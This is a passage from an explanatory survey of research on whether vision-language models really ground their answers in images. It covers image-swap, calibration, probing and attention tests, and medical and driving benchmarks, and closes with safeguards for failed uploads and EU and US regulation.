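| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B | 48.6% → 29.4% | 56.8% → 27.5% | 1.5 |

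Shi and colleagues write that reasoning models are nearly three times as vulnerable, but this fits only the three larger Qwen3-VL pairs. Reasoning models also started from higher scores. Kimi-VL's reasoning version lost more than its instruction-tuned version and still ended up more accurate. (The normal scores appear to be for image A, although the definition calls for B. The two differ by at most 6.3 points, so this changes little.)

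The models could read the new image. When the researchers ended the response and sent "Check the image again and re-examine" as a new user message, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B recovered from 34.1% to 85.4% accuracy. The image and the earlier text were the same in both cases. Even when image B had nothing to do with the question, this model detected the change only 35.6% of the time after its own remark, compared with 98.3% after the user's request.

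The team attributes the failure to weak attention to the image. Doubling that attention raised the post-swap accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning version from 36.6% to 54.8%, so attention evidently plays a part, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the 235-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy was 51 points higher after the user's request than after the model's own remark, while attention to the image was only 1% to 29% higher in the four layers measured. The model may rely on its own notes until someone else questions them.

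Relying on those notes is normally sensible, since images don't change while a model is reasoning. The experiment shows that a model's statement that it will look again shouldn't count as a second check, which matters most when the first reading was mistaken. It doesn't show that traces are usually wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) identifies a similar conflict at the final answer, where the trace may support a different answer from the image. Its method doesn't change the trace, but shifts attention from the text towards selected parts of the image as the model answers.

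A model can also create new pictures as it reasons, for example by adding a line to a diagram. *See2Think* (2026) examined this in GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. The models generally chose a relevant visual operation but had more trouble carrying it out faithfully and using the resulting picture. An extra picture in a reasoning trace therefore does not prove that the answer depends on it.

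### What a confidence score reflects

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A model that gets 70% of chart questions right can be well calibrated by stating 70% confidence every time, without checking whether it read any particular chart correctly.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether stated confidence responds to the trace. They compared the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B with a version trained by the method in *VL-Calibration* (2026). That method has the model state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning, and combines them as

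overall confidence = 2 × c_seeing × c_reasoning / (c_seeing + c_reasoning)

The harmonic mean of the two confidence values is closer to the lower one. If confidence is 0.3 in seeing and 0.9 in reasoning, the harmonic mean is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. Doubt about the image should therefore lower the overall score.

The experiments suggest that confidence scores respond too little to show reliably whether the image was used. Yang and colleagues replaced only the description of the image within a trace. The model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases before calibration training and in 82% to 90% after it. Some of this stability may be justified, because two different descriptions can be equally accurate, so they also compared correct traces with flawed ones. In the 8-billion-parameter version, calibration training shrank the difference in confidence between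 them, even though the trained model was well calibrated by the usual measure.

Signs of doubt in the trace had little effect on confidence either. The team measured confidence just before and just after remarks such as "wait" or "let me recheck". On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and neither model became systematically less confident. One trace contained six hesitations and ended in a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

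These tests concern the trace, but a model could in principle base its confidence on the image instead. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to testing this by blurring the part of the image that a question asks about and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change. Across six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

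It may have been correct for some of those answers to stay the same, but not for others. Zhang gives six examples where three models all assigned a probability above 0.99 to a wrong answer, and blurring the relevant region made almost no difference. A user who saw only that probability would have had no sign that the answer was wrong.

Insensitivity to blurring is not a reliable warning either. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the error rate was 10.5% for the fifth of questions with the smallest changes and zero for the fifth with the largest. On MMVP, the error rate was lower for the fifth with the smallest changes, at 15.0% compared with 25.0% for the fifth with the largest. As with the vision veto, a threshold that helps on one task may do harm on another. The model's ordinary answer probability was the best signal in 10 of 18 pairings of model and benchmark.

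### Looking for mirages in internal states

With an open model, researchers can look for signs of ungrounded answering inside the model. *Mirage Probes* trains simple classifiers to do this. To get labelled examples, the researchers run each question with and without its image:

- A response counts as mirage-like if both runs give the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1).
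- It counts as non-mirage-like if the run without the image expresses uncertainty about the missing picture or says that the question is unanswerable without it.
- The researchers discard cases where the model answers without the image but gives a different answer, or different details, with it.

A classifier could learn to recognise the topic of a question instead of the model's behaviour. To limit this, the researchers use GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each question four times. When some wordings produce a mirage-like response and others don't, they train the classifier on one wording of each kind, so the image and the meaning of the question are the same in both examples.

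The table shows how often classifiers trained on these pairs assigned the right label across three benchmarks. Guessing would score 50%. The text classifier uses only the words of the response.

| Classifier's input | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the response | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Internal states with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference between internal states with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

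The internal states hold some information that the wording doesn't, but not enough to check single answers reliably. On VQA-RAD, the easiest benchmark for the classifiers, the middle row would be 75.0% and 72.0%. The researchers write that this kind of classifier always beat the text classifier, but in their results for Ovis on MedXpertQA, one set of internal states gave 63.3% and the text gave 66.7%, from only 18 training examples.

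The high scores in the last row call for caution because they depend on a second run without the image, and the label comes from comparing the two runs. If the internal states from the second run include those from the model's reply, the classifier may mostly be detecting whether that reply mentions a missing image.

The label is also only a proxy for image use, because a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it was present. A model that declines to answer without an image may still misuse one when it is provided. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they cannot directly observe whether a response with an image is a mirage.

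They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one where the model answers from patterns in the text and one where it builds a false picture internally. If so, removing guessable questions from benchmarks would address only the first kind. The evidence for this is indirect, and consists mainly of the classifiers' better performance on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues to their answers.

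### Comparing attention with the right part of the image

In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) test whether a model attends to the right part of an image when it processes a particular word. They assembled 1,000 photographs with 31,433 marked regions for concepts such as colours, textures, objects and actions. Each model receives a photograph and a fixed caption built from the photograph's marked concepts. For a word like "belt", they take the attention from that word to every part of the image and compare it with the region marked as the belt.

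None of the 26 open models did well. InternVL3.5-14B had the best average precision, which is higher when a model attends more to the marked region than to the rest of the image. It scored 31.2 out of 100, compared with 5.8 for random attention. InternVL3.5-38B had the highest rate of placing its most attended point inside the marked region, at 38.7%.

The main test used fixed captions, so it doesn't cover claims the models made themselves. When eight models wrote their own captions, average precision rose from 27.9 to 38.8, probably because models tend to mention things they can locate. Better captions were only weakly associated with better-placed attention (correlation 0.18).

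Across 16 models, average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with an average score on three hallucination benchmarks. This supports the idea that models that attend to the right place tend to make fewer unsupported statements. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.89, even if we treat related models as independent. The correlation may also arise because generally stronger models do better on both measures. An auditor also can't use a correlation between models to determine whether a particular answer is grounded.

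Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attention to a region doesn't prove that the region affected the answer. A model's score also depends on how researchers extract the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28.4 with attention but 11.8 with GradCAM, a method based on how sensitive the output is to each part of the image.

### Choosing a check

The checks differ in how much access they need, and more access doesn't always give a clearer answer.

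| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each step (Uppaal and colleagues) | The image, the trace and a capable judge | True statements that came from guessing or didn't affect the answer |
| Stated confidence (Yang and colleagues) | The output only | Misread images, because the score may reflect typical accuracy on similar questions |
| Blurring the relevant region (Zhang) | Repeated queries and output probabilities | Whether an unchanged answer was justified |
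| Swapping the image during reasoning (Shi and colleagues) | Control over the model's unfinished response, and a similar image with a different answer | Errors in the first reading |
| Classifying internal states (*Mirage Probes*) | Internal states and labelled examples, plus a second run for the best results | Whether the model used an image it could have done without |
| Comparing attention with marked regions (Chen and colleagues) | Attention weights and marked images | Whether the attended region affected the answer |

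Researchers can't run several of these checks on closed models. Shi and colleagues could not run their swap test on Gemini 3 Flash Preview because its interface doesn't let users insert text into the model's response. The closed models in these experiments are all older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

A user with only chat access can change the relevant detail in an image and ask the question again in a new conversation. If the total on a scanned invoice changes from £240 to £420 and the reasoning trace still gives £240, the model did not take that figure from the new image. This test can expose a description that was true only by luck, which judging the trace cannot do.

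A request for a second look should also come from the user in a new message. When Shi and colleagues swapped the image and asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to look again, it scored 86.1%, close to its normal 88.5%. But the correct answer for the old image is always wrong for the new one, so this test can't measure how often such a request makes a model abandon a right answer.

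## What the gap means for medicine and driving

A model that answers from expectations instead of the image does well on typical cases and badly on unusual ones, and in medicine and driving the unusual cases often matter most. Stress tests in both fields have found models that keep much of their accuracy without the image. However, most of these models are old, and some of the tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The simplest danger is that a scan never reaches the model, and this is also the easiest to prevent.

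### High accuracy and missed patients

Suppose 5% of the scans at a clinic show a disease. The table compares two invented models on 1,000 scans.

| | Always answers "normal" | Reads the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease found | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 0 of 950 | 76 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 91.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 91% |

The first model has the higher accuracy but misses every sick patient. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on sick and healthy patients, shows the problem because a model that gives every patient the same answer scores 50%.

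Some people reply that outcomes in the population served matter most. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed that patients did better with them. If patients also do better when a hospital uses a model, how the model gets its answers may not matter much.

That reply is fair when the trial weights missed diseases by the harm they cause and the hospital's patients resemble those in the trial. It fails when the population changes. On a ward where 40% of patients have the disease, the model that always answers "normal" drops from 95% accuracy to 60%.

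It also fails when doctors treat the model's answer as new evidence. Suppose a patient's history suggests a 30% chance of disease, and a model reports that the scan is positive. If the model got its answer from the scan, and positive results are nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of 79%. If the model inferred its answer from the same history, the probability should stay at 30%. A doctor who can't tell these cases apart will count the history twice, even if the model is usually right.

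### Medical quiz questions under stress

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran six models through a series of stress tests. The first removed the images from quiz questions published by two medical journals, JAMA (1,141 questions) and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM, 743 questions). The second used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had agreed could not be answered properly without the image. The table shows accuracy with and without the images for five of the models.

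| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The small losses on JAMA reflect the questions more than the models, since the clinicians also rated most of the JAMA questions as solvable from the text. The last column is more informative. Random guessing would score 20%, so GPT-5 kept about 38% of its advantage over guessing on questions that were supposed to need the image. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, which is the right response to a missing image.

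In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Once all four had been replaced, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the images but rose to 90.9% with them. The text-only guesses must therefore have depended on the original set of options. Perhaps one option stood out from the others, or the model may have memorized the set, since many of these questions consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

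The results from reordering the options are weaker. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points (ten questions) without the images and gained 4.6 points (eight questions) with them. The team interprets the loss as reliance on option order and the gain as probably noise, but the two changes are similar in size.

For 40 questions, the team also replaced the image with one that supported a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But the text stayed the same, so a model could only reach the new answer by using the new image, and GPT-5 did so about half the time. The team acknowledges that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

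The study combines five of its tests into a robustness score, which needs careful reading because two of its parts conflict. One penalises a model for losing accuracy when the images are removed, and the other penalises it for staying above chance without them. A model that sensibly refuses to diagnose from a missing image therefore loses points on the first part and gains them on the second.

### Radiologists' cases and confident errors

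In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) compared frontier models with radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and the best model about 30%, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had passed the level of radiologists in training.

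A second version, RadLE 2.0, tested 16 models on 200 cases in 2026. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If p is the chance of being right and k the number of points at stake, the expected score for answering is

p × k − (1 − p) × k = (2p − 1) × k

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a model should then decline to answer.

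Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a person. Several models would have done much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

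These results show that accuracy has grown faster than the models' ability to judge when they are likely to be wrong. They don't show whether a model that gave a wrong diagnosis misread the scan, ignored it or reasoned badly about it.

*Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, December 2026) makes the stronger claim that larger models, longer inputs and more computation raise average accuracy but also raise the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The underlying study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), gave 34 language models 200 radiology questions under six conditions. All the questions were text, which Yesil's article doesn't mention.

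Radiologists marked which of the wrong options could lead to serious harm. The researchers also asked each question repeatedly and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. An answer is "dangerously overconfident" if it is wrong, clinically risky and given with a confidence of at least 0.80.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Contradicts the evidence | Dangerously overconfident |
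|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| With one retrieved passage | 76.0% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| With a report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| With an explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

On average, dangerous errors were no more common with either kind of retrieval than with the question alone. The multi-step search raised accuracy by 4.6 points and did not change the rate of dangerous overconfidence. Compared with the single passage, it gave higher accuracy but also more frequent dangerous overconfidence, and this part of the result best fits Yesil's account. The last row is an upper limit because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote their explanations.

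Wind and colleagues conclude that safety can't be inferred from accuracy, but leave open whether this also applies to radiology with images. Their results also matter for any system that relies on repeated answers, because a model may repeat the same mistake consistently. When the models had only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors.

### Another patient's heart trace

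Clinical prediction gives a model much more text than a quiz question does. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used emergency department records to test whether models benefit from a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The models received the ECG as a picture, along with the medical history, vital signs and test results available 90 minutes after arrival. They predicted whether the patient would need intensive care, and whether the patient would deteriorate within a day, for example by needing mechanical ventilation.

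The researchers ran each case with the patient's own ECG, with the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome, and with no ECG. They tested four open models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma4-4B and MedGemma1.5-4B. On intensive care, all four did slightly worse with the patient's own ECG than with the other patient's. On deterioration, the two Qwen models did best with the patient's own ECG.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Qwen3.5-4B's balanced accuracy in predicting intensive care was 52.3% with the right ECG and 53.4% without any, and a constant answer would score 50%. A model that can barely predict the outcome from any source would show little benefit from the ECG even if it used it.

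The team also trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The other used the team's own method, which trains four extra tokens that can influence the answer only through the image tokens. This method then teaches the model to favour the correct answer more strongly when it has the right ECG.

| Balanced accuracy | Right ECG | Wrong ECG | No ECG |
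|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Intensive care, team's method | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Deterioration, LoRA | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Deterioration, team's method | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.6% |

The team's method made the model depend on the right ECG, but the LoRA version was more accurate on both tasks and hardly used the ECG at all. (The low scores in the last column for the team's method are no surprise. Without an image, the trained tokens have no route to the answer, so the model behaves much like the untrained one.)

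The reply about outcomes is partly persuasive here. An emergency department that only wants to forecast demand for intensive care beds would reasonably choose the LoRA version and could leave out the ECG. But nobody should tell a doctor that this forecast takes the patient's ECG into account, because another patient's ECG would have produced almost the same result.

Some reports on specialised systems are more favourable. Cleveland Clinic's *AI System Combines Images With Written Impressions to Accurately Read Cardiac MRI* describes high accuracy in real-world clinical evaluations of CMR-CLIP, a model trained on heart scans paired with their reports. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* states that its radiology model was the only system tested to reach the pass standard in a simulated FRCR, a British radiology exam. Both reports come from the organisations that developed the models. High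 accuracy on real scans is encouraging, but comparing it with the same model's accuracy when given the wrong scans would be a better test of grounding.

### Driving questions with a black screen

In DriveLM-nuScenes, a widely used set of driving questions, about 78.6% of the answers about the car's next movement are "going straight". A model could therefore score well on these questions by always giving that answer, much like the medical model that always answers "normal". *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a more balanced benchmark built from this data. The paper tests 12 models on normal pictures, completely black ones, and pictures degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or a failed camera.

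Damaged pictures made people much less accurate but changed most models' scores very little. That would be impressive if the models could still make out the scene, so the important control is the black pictures, which show no scene at all. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy. Perception questions ask, for example, whether another vehicle is turning, and behaviour questions ask what the model's own car will do next.

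| | Perception, normal → black | Behaviour, normal → black |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 25% |
| People | 93.3% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% → 59.5% | 25.5% → 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% → 58.5% | 36.5% → 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% → 50.0% | 32.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% → 56.5% | 30.0% → 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% → 34.5% | 33.5% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% → 23.5% | 23.0% → 36.5% |
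| Phi-3 | 54.5% → 17.5% | 26.5% → 30.0% |

On the perception questions, four of the seven models did about as well with a black screen as with the road in view. They had help from the text of the questions, which includes the camera name and the object's coordinates, from which a model can guess how the object is moving. The other three models lost 20 to 37 points with the black screen, so they were using the pictures. The behaviour results are little help in judging image use because most of the models scored close to chance even with normal pictures.

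Grading the written explanations further hid the problem. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the grader, and GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions when the images were black. Advice such as "maintain a safe distance" is reasonable on almost any road, so a model can give it without seeing the image. People answered 93.3% of the questions correctly but received a perception score of only 47.7 out of 100, because they did not explain their choices.

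The models could sometimes recognize a damaged picture but seldom mentioned the damage unprompted. LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified blurred pictures in more than 70% of cases, yet it answered "going ahead" under every kind of damage. When the question mentioned the damage, several models answered more cautiously. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 19.6 points on average, partly because it began to respond that it couldn't determine the answer. In a car, such a response is better than a lucky guess, provided that another system can take over or stop the car.

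A later paper, *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), tries to improve the prompts by adding information about the scene to the question. This may help a model understand the scene, but it also gives the model more text to guess from, so the method needs its own black-screen test. The models tested in DriveBench are now far behind GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so we can't tell from its results how these newer models would handle a failed camera. The reversed road pictures that de Curtò and colleagues used would be a harder test for them.

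### When a scan fails to upload

Asadi and colleagues warn that an image can fail to upload, or disappear between two programs in a larger system, without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 scans to a model and 0.2% of the uploads fail, an invented rate. The model then receives 20 requests without a scan. At a mirage rate of 60%, it describes a scan anyway in 12 of them:

10,000 × 0.002 × 0.60 = 12 fabricated readings

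Even if all 12 are wrong, they would lower the model's overall accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, so routine performance figures would not reveal them. The readings could still do serious harm, especially since the diagnoses that models invent tend to be diseases. The 60% is the low end of the averages in *Mirage*. Most models reached 90% or more with a common evaluation instruction, and at that rate the hospital would get at least 18 fabricated readings.

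The first safeguard is ordinary software that checks, before the model receives a request, that a file is attached, opens, isn't blank, and has the same patient number as the request. These checks would stop all 20 requests in the example, whatever the model's mirage rate, but they wouldn't help when a model receives the right scan and doesn't use it.

A second safeguard is the comparison with and without the image from the companion to the *Mirage* study. That system, MARCUS, has three specialised models for ECGs, heart ultrasound and cardiac MRI, each built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* describes the controlling program's check in three steps:

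1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the answers.
2. It asks the question again without the image, and flags the response if the model is similarly confident.
3. It combines both comparisons into a confidence score, and a low score leads to a refusal or a warning.

MARCUS had a mirage rate of zero, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. This is less surprising than it sounds because, when an image is missing, the run meant to include it and the run without it receive the same input, so their answers should match and trigger the flag. A simple check for an attached file would catch the same cases.

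The comparison is more useful when an image is present, but it may flag a model that read the scan carefully if the history pointed to the same diagnosis. It may also pass a model that ignored the scan but happened to vary its wording. The zero would therefore be more informative alongside the rate of needless refusals, which AshleyLab's summary doesn't give. Wind and colleagues found that models often repeat their high-risk errors, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the first step.

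MARCUS was also accurate, answering 87% of ECG questions correctly on data from Stanford, where its training data came from, and 91% on data from another hospital. Its cardiac MRI scores, 88% and 85%, are harder to interpret. The correct choice in about 67% of the released MRI questions is "None of the other options", so a model that always chose it would score about 67% without looking at a scan. The developers say they added this feature to the original questions, and it is unclear which version produced the published scores. They describe MARCUS as a research tool.

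### Declining to answer and asking a person

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure, which RadLE 2.0 rewards. This works only if the model's confidence is higher on cases it can handle than on those it can't. Microsoft's *Introducing CARE-X* lists the lack of calibrated confidence among the main gaps in current radiology models.

Giving a model the option to answer "Unknown" is not enough either. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" and removed the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Ruling out one of five options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, so the gain is about what one would expect if the model ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the other four. The school mathematics tests by Croteau and Heffernan suggest that explicitly instructing a model to report missing information works much better.

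The last safeguard is a person who checks the result. A radiologist who reads only the model's report may not notice a missing file that would be obvious on opening the scan, because a fabricated report looks like any other. The check has to start from the image, since a fluent explanation does not prove that the model used the scan, although Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) describe explanations as a way for physicians to understand and verify a model's rationale.

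Reviewers can also lose practice. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. Without the tool, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Hospitals could reduce the risk by having doctors record their own reading of some scans before they see the model's.

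Patients who upload their own scans to a chatbot have no one reviewing its answers, and they may not get a warning. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports research that found models don't consistently add medical disclaimers when they interpret images. A message confirming which file the chatbot received would be more useful than a disclaimer, which wouldn't tell the patient that the upload had failed.

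### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which seems to cover a failed upload. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Neither article requires evidence that an answer depends on the image. For cars, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to existing vehicle-approval law.

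These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device, but not software intended to analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration therefore regulates models sold to read scans. General chatbots are harder to classify, because the device rules depend on a product's intended use, and people upload scans to chatbots sold for other purposes.

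Developers can provide the missing evidence without a new rule. Asadi and colleagues propose that every evaluation of a multimodal model include a run with the images removed, and that developers report the difference in accuracy. It would also be useful to test medical systems with another patient's scan and driving systems with images of another road, since the ECG study shows that an image can improve a model's accuracy even when the right image helps no more than a wrong one.
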